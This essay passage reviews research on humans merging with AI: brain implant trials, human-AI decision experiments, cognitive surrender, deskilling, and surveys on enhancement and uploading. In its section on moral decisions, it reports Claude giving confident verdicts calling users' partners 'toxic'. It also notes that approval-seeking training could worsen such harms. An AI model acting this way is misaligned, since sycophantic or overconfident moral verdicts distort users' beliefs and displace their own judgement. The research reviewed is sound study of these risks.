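Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, think that implants for healthy people raise fundamental questions about conscious selfhood and about who people ought to be. The trials can answer only some of the practical questions about implants. They show how surgery goes wrong, how long electrodes last and how much training a decoder needs, and most of that would apply to healthy people too.

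The trials have too few participants to rule out rare harms. If none of 30 people had a serious change of personality, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That risk would be far too high for a lawyer who wanted an implant only to read contracts faster.

Patients also have a different point of comparison from healthy buyers. Someone who regains speech may feel like their old self again because they remember being able to talk, whereas a healthy person who gained a new ability would have no earlier self with that ability to return to. Patients also have more to gain, so they are probably more willing to tolerate a clumsy device, and people who volunteer for the first trials may be unusually adventurous.

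The kind of implant matters as much as the kind of person. The cursor and speech trials provide little evidence about a device meant to make healthy people more motivated or less anxious, which would have more in common with deep brain stimulation. Researchers could ask volunteers and their relatives about the volunteers' values beforehand, then repeat the questions with the stimulation on and off, ideally without the volunteers knowing which setting they were on. If a mother cared less about her children only when the stimulation was on, she and her doctors could then find out.

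## Experiments with people who think with AI

Very few people have a brain implant, but many already ask a chatbot what to write, believe or do. Torres says the merge has already begun, and describes AI as insinuating itself into every corner of life. Shaw and Nave (2026) put this claim in psychological terms in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system that works outside the brain.

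If constant use of AI counts as merging, some people, but not all, have plainly begun to merge. When Shaw and Nave gave 485 people a chatbot to consult on a set of puzzles, 170 used it once or never, and those 170 did about as well as people without a chatbot. The important question for human values is what happens to people who do rely on AI. They might stop contributing anything of their own, lose the habit of judging for themselves, or all start to think alike.

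### What the person still adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. To compare different tasks, it expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

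Two tasks from one of the studies they reviewed suggest why. In the first, which was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In the second, which was to identify birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and people with the AI 90. Someone who knows birds well can probably tell when the AI has made a mistake, while someone who is bad at spotting fake reviews will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Across all the experiments, combining people with AI brought a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where they were worse.

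As AI improves, more tasks should come to resemble the hotel reviews. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the 2024 analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so the new result does not show that the shortfall has grown. AI agents also did nearly all the reviewing, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies gave the same result, which fits the earlier argument that the human brain becomes the weak part of a hybrid.

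Trials with doctors have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

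Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each, with different resources for different cases (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, since updated). The plans were better when doctors could use GPT-5.4, though still worse than those of leading AI systems alone. Doctors who used the AI averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case, which looks more like a quick consultation than a merger. They also left out many of its good suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' own plans and the AI as the doctors had used it. The doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had missed. But the calculation adds only the good suggestions, which a doctor would have to identify while treating a patient.

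Beginners can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5 per cent of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, 85 per cent of the students with AI found the right diagnosis and none of the others did. The AI must have supplied most of the knowledge in that case, so the trial is much better evidence of how much students can do with AI than of what they had learned.

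All these experiments set the goal in advance and counted correct answers, so they did not test what people contribute by choosing the goal. A patient may know far less medicine than an AI and still be the only one who can say whether she would prefer three good months at home to six in hospital. More capable AI does not make her judgment redundant, and she would stop contributing it only if she let the AI make this choice too.

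### Following advice that is wrong

In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

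People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for those who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

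The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones many people would have given anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that it misled people, and is large given that nobody had to use the chatbot. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as a driver does with satellite navigation.

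In another experiment, with 450 participants, people surrendered less when they earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that always argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable AI 48 per cent of the time and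 the reliable one 38 per cent, so they had not learned whether their AI was reliable. In a further experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

Feedback worked well in both studies, but it hardly exists for questions about values. A man who decides to stop speaking to his brother isn't shown the correct answer a minute later. If people can't recognise bad advice about physics without an answer key, they may find it even harder to recognise bad advice about how to live. On the other hand, they may have firmer opinions about their family relationships than about physics.

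Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, though not always. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians an AI's answers to questions about skin disease, along with the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. When the AI was wrong and its sources did not seem to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder, but the physicians were clearly using their judgement, and a plausible citation could mislead them.

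### What happens to people's skills

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it. Those who had used it also skipped more problems.

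Part of that gap probably came from the experiment's design. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak students could pass by asking the AI. In a second experiment they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent versus 77 per cent, or 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer large enough to rule out chance.

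How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Those who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use it, so those who wanted hints may have been more interested in learning. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial in which high-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm.

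The participants probably didn't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, so those who had just been getting answers from AI may not have thought the last three problems were worth the effort. That habit would still be worrying if it spread to things that matter to them. There is less evidence on months of real use, but Shaw and Nave cite a study suggesting that doctors who regularly use AI during endoscopies can become worse at finding problems without it.

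A person can lose a skill without losing any of their values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They can still go where they want. But a woman who could no longer work out what she thought of a friend's behaviour without asking a chatbot would have lost a skill she needs to act on her values.

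### Handing over moral decisions

Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the lead researchers work. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

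The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which could badly distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, though that would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Severe cases of handing over moral judgement were rarer still. Such a user might say, "I only trust your ethical guidance," as Theodore might to his adviser.

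Milder cases were more common in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and Claude replied with confident verdicts, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

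That complaint is partly reassuring, because someone who can tell that a message did not sound like them still has a standard of their own to judge it by. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a user had adopted moral judgements that were not their own. But they could only have found one if the user had said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values had really changed would be among the least likely to complain.

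Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others. A company that trained its chatbot to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though a change in who sends feedback could explain it.

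### Whether people are becoming more alike

AI can make each person's work better while making everyone's work more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people with AI produced ideas 0.27 standard deviations more creative than those of people without it, but the variety of ideas across a group fell by 0.86. The second figure comes from just six comparisons with 1,017 participants in total. Without the most extreme comparison, the drop would be 0.66, which is still substantial.

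Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, varied which part of the work people handed over to AI. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and some thought of their own metaphors and used it to polish their explanations. A program then represented each metaphor's meaning as a list of numbers and scored how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Higher scores mean less variety.

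| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own ideas, polished by AI | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Ideas from AI | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they drew on the idioms of other languages. When AI supplied the ideas, both groups became less varied and the difference between them almost disappeared. Using AI to polish the writing barely reduced the variety of the metaphors but made the explanations more alike. A separate panel of 351 people gave higher ratings to writers who got their ideas from AI, so each writer has a reason to use it this way even though it reduces the group's variety. Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language avoided this conflict, getting better ratings while keeping their metaphors varied.

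These results may not apply to people who leave most of the writing to AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied people who write with AI's help and rarely studied AI that writes with a person's help.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured only similarity among AI models, which is easy to confuse with similarity among people. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

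Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this measure. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. The original answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. But different instructions produced more variety, and Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers for comparison, so many people might also have said that time is a river.

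If models resemble one another, people who use different chatbots may still receive the same ideas, but they won't necessarily end up as alike as the chatbots. Dong and Yakura asked AI models to imitate each of their participants. Even the most varied set of fluent imitations was less varied than the metaphors of people who had taken ideas from AI. The participants had evidently chosen among the suggestions, changed them or ignored them.

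### Why growing sameness is not a hivemind

The members of a hivemind must together form a further agent, and people who write similar metaphors have not done so. They make no decisions together, don't feel what the others feel, and may not even know that the others exist. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case could ask the same chatbot for help and give speeches in nearly the same style, while each tried as hard as possible to defeat the other. Torres does predict a digital hive mind, but expects it to come from a quite different process, in which uploaded people exchange memories directly.

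Sameness could still bring some of what people fear about the Borg. If millions of people got their opinions from similar models, fewer of them would be able to notice a mistake the models shared. A company could also shift many users' views at once by changing its chatbot, without the users deciding anything as a group. The users would think alike without the intimacy or common purpose that Danaher and Petersen hope a hivemind would provide.

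Unlike members of the Borg, the users are still separate people, so they can resist this in ordinary ways. They can think of their own ideas before they ask for help, as Dong and Yakura's polishing group did, or talk to a friend who disagrees with them.

### From a short experiment to a lasting change in values

None of these experiments measured what people cared about before and after a long period of using AI. Most lasted less than an hour and used puzzles, diagnoses or metaphors. They can show that AI causes an effect and which conditions weaken it, but not whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up, as it did with Gandhi's pills.

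Short experiments are especially bad at detecting small changes that build up. A trial needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. To detect an effect a tenth as large, it would need about 40,000 in each group. Suppose a chatbot reduced people's concern for strangers by 0.02 standard deviations a week (an invented figure) and none of this faded. A one-week trial of ordinary size would almost certainly miss the change. After a year it would be just over one standard deviation, and a trial with a few dozen people could detect it.

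A useful trial would therefore have to last for months. It would be hard to find people willing to give up AI for that long, but researchers could give everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaved. One version might give verdicts on personal dilemmas, while the other asked users what mattered to them before offering an opinion. Participants and their relatives could answer questions about values, as in the test suggested for brain stimulation. A few weeks without the chatbot would take the place of switching off the device. People's values change over a year anyway, so the difference between the groups would matter more than the change in either. If people who received verdicts had moved towards the chatbot's opinions and could not explain why, that would be good evidence that they had drifted rather than simply learned something.

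## What people and institutions say they want

Researchers in several studies have asked people whether they would want to start merging with machines. The answers depend a great deal on who would get a device and why. No study has yet tracked people's values through years of merging.

### Implants for patients and for healthy people

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain. Its 2022 report, *AI and Human Enhancement*, found that 20 per cent would want a chip that helped them process information better, while 78 per cent would not. Thirteen per cent thought widespread use of such chips would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and 31 per cent were not sure.

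People were much keener on treatment. Seventy-seven per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured those that would treat mental decline in old age. Only 25 per cent liked the idea of searching the internet by thought, and 42 per cent opposed it. Opinion split almost evenly, 32 per cent to 34, on implants that turn thoughts into text. Support would probably have been higher if the question had described someone like the man with ALS, who uses his implant for something very similar.

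Many respondents shared the critics' worries about merging. Sixty per cent expected that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, and 57 per cent thought the gap between rich and poor would grow. About half thought unwanted changes to the brain would happen often. Sixty-two per cent expected chips to make people more productive at work, but only 24 per cent thought chips would improve people's decisions.

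Pew also asked people to choose between two statements. Sixty-three per cent agreed that chips for faster thinking were "meddling with nature", while 35 per cent preferred the view that humans always try to better themselves and this is no different. Among highly religious people, 81 per cent chose the first statement, while 61 per cent of atheists chose the second. The question forced a choice, though someone could see chips as the latest form of self-improvement and still think they went too far.

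When Pew asked Americans whether an off switch would make widespread use of brain chips more acceptable, 59 per cent said it would. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported this as six in ten Americans being willing to consider an implant if they could turn it on and off. But someone who hated the idea could agree that an off switch would make it more acceptable and still refuse a chip.

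Pew asked a similar question in 2016, when 32 per cent wanted a chip, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The later figure of 20 per cent may be lower because the 2016 question made the chip sound more attractive, by offering a "much improved" ability to concentrate and process information, rather than because Americans had turned against the idea.

### Newer surveys and other countries

Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, tested whether the purpose of a device matters. Each of 1,142 Germans read one of 12 randomly assigned descriptions of a futuristic, non-implanted brain-computer interface that people would wear. The device helped with sight, concentration or control of the hands, and it either restored a lost ability, maintained an average one, made it better than average or extended it beyond the usual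 human range.

Participants were more willing to use a device that restored an ability than one with any other purpose. They were less willing to use one for concentration than one for sight or the hands. They also judged restoring an ability to be fairer and more ethical, and once the researchers took these moral judgements into account, the device's purpose made no further detectable difference to willingness. But participants may have called a device fair partly because they wanted it, so this does not prove that the moral judgements came first.

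In an earlier study by the same team, people accepted an identical improvement in thinking more readily when the user was disabled. They therefore seem to care whether a device helps someone at a disadvantage, as well as what it does. The Germans in the main study leaned slightly towards using the devices, with an average willingness of 4.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, although they might have answered differently about surgery.

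Americans also seem more open to devices they can take off. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* describes a survey of 500 US consumers that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in November 2026. Thirty-nine per cent were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and 29 per cent would use devices controlled by thought. The first figure is nearly twice the share who wanted Pew's chip, but a headband that monitors sleep is a much smaller step than brain surgery. The sample was small, and the firm was looking for signs of a new market.

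The preference for treatment over enhancement may not hold for every technology. *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) surveyed 1,001 people in Dubai about robotic and virtual bodies that a person could control remotely. The most popular of 16 uses was communicating in many languages, which 77.5 per cent supported. Learning came next at 68.7 per cent, ahead of helping people with reduced mobility at 64.5 per cent. Immortality, another of the uses, was not among the four most popular. People in Dubai may be unusually keen on enhancement, or people anywhere may object to it less when nothing enters the body. The survey cannot show which explanation is right because it did not ask about implants.

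Even where people support treatment, patients may not feel free to refuse it. In *Beyond privacy calculus*, Wang and Yin (2026) surveyed 337 Chinese adults about wearable medical devices. They point out that people adopt these devices because their health requires it, rather than choosing them as they would an ordinary product. Participants recruited one another, so the sample may not represent China well. But the role of medical need is still a good reason not to predict healthy people's choices from patients' acceptance of implants.

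### How people see those who enhance or upload themselves

In 2019 Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary reported that people tend to dehumanise those who use technology to think better than normal. Participants saw such people as less capable of emotion and more like robots. They did not react this way to people who used the same products to restore a lost ability.

This finding complicates the fear that merged people would look down on everyone else, because enhanced people may be the ones who lose standing as long as implants are rare. But comparing someone to a robot in a questionnaire is much milder than denying them rights, and people can dislike a group that has power over them. An executive with an implant, for example, might seem cold to her staff but still decide which of them keep their jobs.

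Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) examined attitudes to mind uploading in four studies with 952 participants. People who knew and enjoyed science fiction were much more likely to approve of it. Those who cared strongly about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn it. People who feared death were more accepting, and so were people who condemned suicide. The last result suggests that many people who condemned suicide saw uploading as a way to stay alive, because if they had thought it killed the person, they would have had reason to condemn it as suicide.

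In later work, the same group linked approval of uploading to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. If such people were also the first to upload, their values might not represent those of humanity as a whole. This would matter most in a world like Hanson's, where most of the population are copies of a few people. But people who approve of a technology in a questionnaire may not volunteer for it, and price or illness might have more influence on who went first.

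Philosophers mostly doubt that a person would survive uploading. In a 2020 survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. Fifty-four per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the answer "death", and 27 per cent "survival".

### Moral character and being the same person

Ordinary people seem to judge whether someone is still the same person differently from how any of the main philosophical theories would. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) ran five experiments in which people judged how much various mental changes would alter someone's identity. Changes to moral character mattered most. Losing personal memories also mattered, but changes to perception and basic thinking skills had much less effect.

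In a 2015 study, Strohminger and Nichols looked for the same pattern among 248 relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. The relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become a different person in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and least likely in ALS, which mainly affects movement. Moral change predicted this feeling, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

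If this is how people think, they might accept a memory chip or a silicon visual system fairly easily, and the man whose stimulator gave him a passion for Johnny Cash would still seem like himself. But they might feel that they had lost a woman whose implant made her cruel. Most people may therefore closely connect the survival of human values in a merger with the survival of the person.

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that these studies measure how similar someone is to their past self, not whether they are still the same individual. A wife may say that her husband is "not the man I married" and still visit him in hospital because he is her husband. This is a strong objection to using the studies to decide whether Dave survives his hundred operations, but they are still relevant to merging because the wife's complaint describes a real loss even if her husband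 is still alive.

Kevin Tobia (2015) based an experiment on Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Participants were more likely to think a man had become someone else if the injury made him cruel than if it made him kind. Moral enhancement might therefore disturb families less than moral decline would.

People may still be reluctant to enhance the traits they consider central to themselves. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) found that healthy young people were much less willing to take a drug to improve a trait such as social comfort than to improve memory. But this difference disappeared when advertising slogans presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves. A company that sold implants would have reason to use similar slogans, whatever its device did to people's characters.

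### What institutions want to protect

The Transhumanist Declaration mainly supports personal choice. A group of transhumanists drafted it in 1998, and their organisation, now called Humanity+, adopted the present version in 2009. It calls for wide freedom to use technologies for memory, concentration, longer life and many other purposes. It also supports solidarity, respect for individual rights, and the well-being of all beings that can feel, including animals and future artificial minds. It does not mention people who would enhance themselves only because their competitors had.

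The Catholic Church gives more weight to **the body and equal dignity**. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education briefly discuss transhumanism in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a document about AI. They support scientific progress but hold that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so the body has dignity too. They accuse both transhumanists and posthumanists of treating the body as an obstacle. The accusation fits some enthusiasts for uploading, but not Bostrom's example of someone who stays fit for 500 years, or Hayles, who rejects the idea of a person as bodiless information.

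In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission welcomes better medicine and asks how far people may go in improving their abilities while keeping the good of the human being as the goal. It sees resentment of human limits as a poor starting point for progress, and argues that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life. On its view, a disability can be part of a person's identity and an occasion for wisdom, which some transhumanist arguments leave out. It also worries that dreams of a transformed humanity divert money and attention from people who are suffering now.

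Some of these objections depend on Christian belief, but an atheist could share others. The commission, for example, fears a division between an enhanced humanity and a "primitive" one heading for extinction, and asks who would have the power to decide which people belonged to which. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, carries more authority in the Church than either document. According to Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, its message is that technology must serve humanity instead of concentrating power or weakening human dignity.

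UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is most concerned with **the freedom and privacy of the mind**. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. A society that followed this advice could not give every child a device like Egan's jewel. The recommendation is much less restrictive for adults who want to enhance their own abilities.

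Campaigners who call themselves "pro-human" want to protect **human control and human relationships**. A coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Hardin (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, the coalition included religious groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations. The declaration's preamble complains of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The remaining clauses are about AI and say, for example, that it should strengthen its users instead of making them feeble, and should not replace family and friends.

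The declaration has no clause on brain implants, which may help explain why it has such different supporters. They include Joe Allen, who wrote a book describing transhumanism as a war against humanity, and London Futurists, which often gives transhumanist ideas a sympathetic hearing. The clause rejecting legal personhood for AI systems could still affect merging in a way its drafters may not have considered, because a court that applied it would have to decide whether an uploaded person was an AI system.

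The Future of Life Institute (2026) also surveyed 1,004 likely US voters, who preferred human control to rapid AI development by eight to one. The survey asked them to choose between opposing statements about AI, so it is weak evidence about merging. Musk also wants people to keep some influence over AI, and thinks implants are the way to keep it.

### Which positions have legal force

Of the positions described here, only Chile's is binding law.

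| Position | Legal force | What it covers for healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist Declaration | None | Supports wide choice of enhancements |
| *Antiqua et Nova* | None | Criticises transhumanism briefly, in a note |
| International Theological Commission | None | Discusses enhancement at length and sets out criteria for judging it |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Not binding, but member states report on their progress | Covers non-medical uses, with special caution about children and workers |
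| Chile's constitution | Binding in Chile | Protects everyone's brain activity and the information drawn from it |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | None | Opposes "altering" humanity, without defining it |

The church documents can still influence what Catholics do, although Zeale explains that the commission's role is to advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. UNESCO's recommendation could become binding in practice if countries wrote it into their own laws.

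Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data drawn from it, and its Supreme Court applied the amendment two years later. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought a headset that recorded his brain activity. The court ordered the American manufacturer, Emotiv, to delete his data. The case shows that the protection extends to healthy people who use consumer devices. The protection limits what companies may do with such devices, but does not address whether people should use them to enhance themselves.

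Several American states have banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants, according to Pew Research Center. These laws give people who do not want a device some of the say they need over whether to get one, but they would not help a self-employed lawyer who loses clients to a faster, enhanced rival.

### Consent, familiarity and what would be good

Surveys are good evidence of what people would agree to now. If most people do not want an implant, a plan for everyone to merge would require changing their minds or pressuring them. But a majority cannot consent or refuse on behalf of a minority. Twenty per cent of American adults is about 50 million people, more than enough to start a race to enhance. The other 80 per cent might then act differently from their answers, because Pew asked what they would want, not what they would do if half their colleagues had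 a chip. A future survey could ask both questions and use the difference to estimate how much of the demand came from pressure.

Surveys cannot show whether merging would be good. Most of the respondents had never met anyone with a brain implant, and no one has been uploaded. Their views could change quickly, as views on in vitro fertilisation did. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought the procedure would go against God's will. Soon after the first baby conceived this way was born healthy in 1978, polls found that most Americans approved.

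Americans who have heard about brain chips seem more likely to have a definite opinion of them, though not always a favourable one. Among those who had heard at least a little, 19 per cent thought widespread use of the chips would be good for society, compared with 13 per cent of all adults. The share who thought it would be bad was almost the same in both groups, at 55 and 56 per cent respectively.

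The reasons people change their minds also matter. People who came to accept in vitro fertilisation had seen healthy children and happy parents, and the procedure had not altered their own brains. If unenhanced people came to accept implants because their relatives with implants were well and still cared about them, that would be similar evidence. Approval that rose only among people with implants would be weaker evidence, because the implants might have caused the change.
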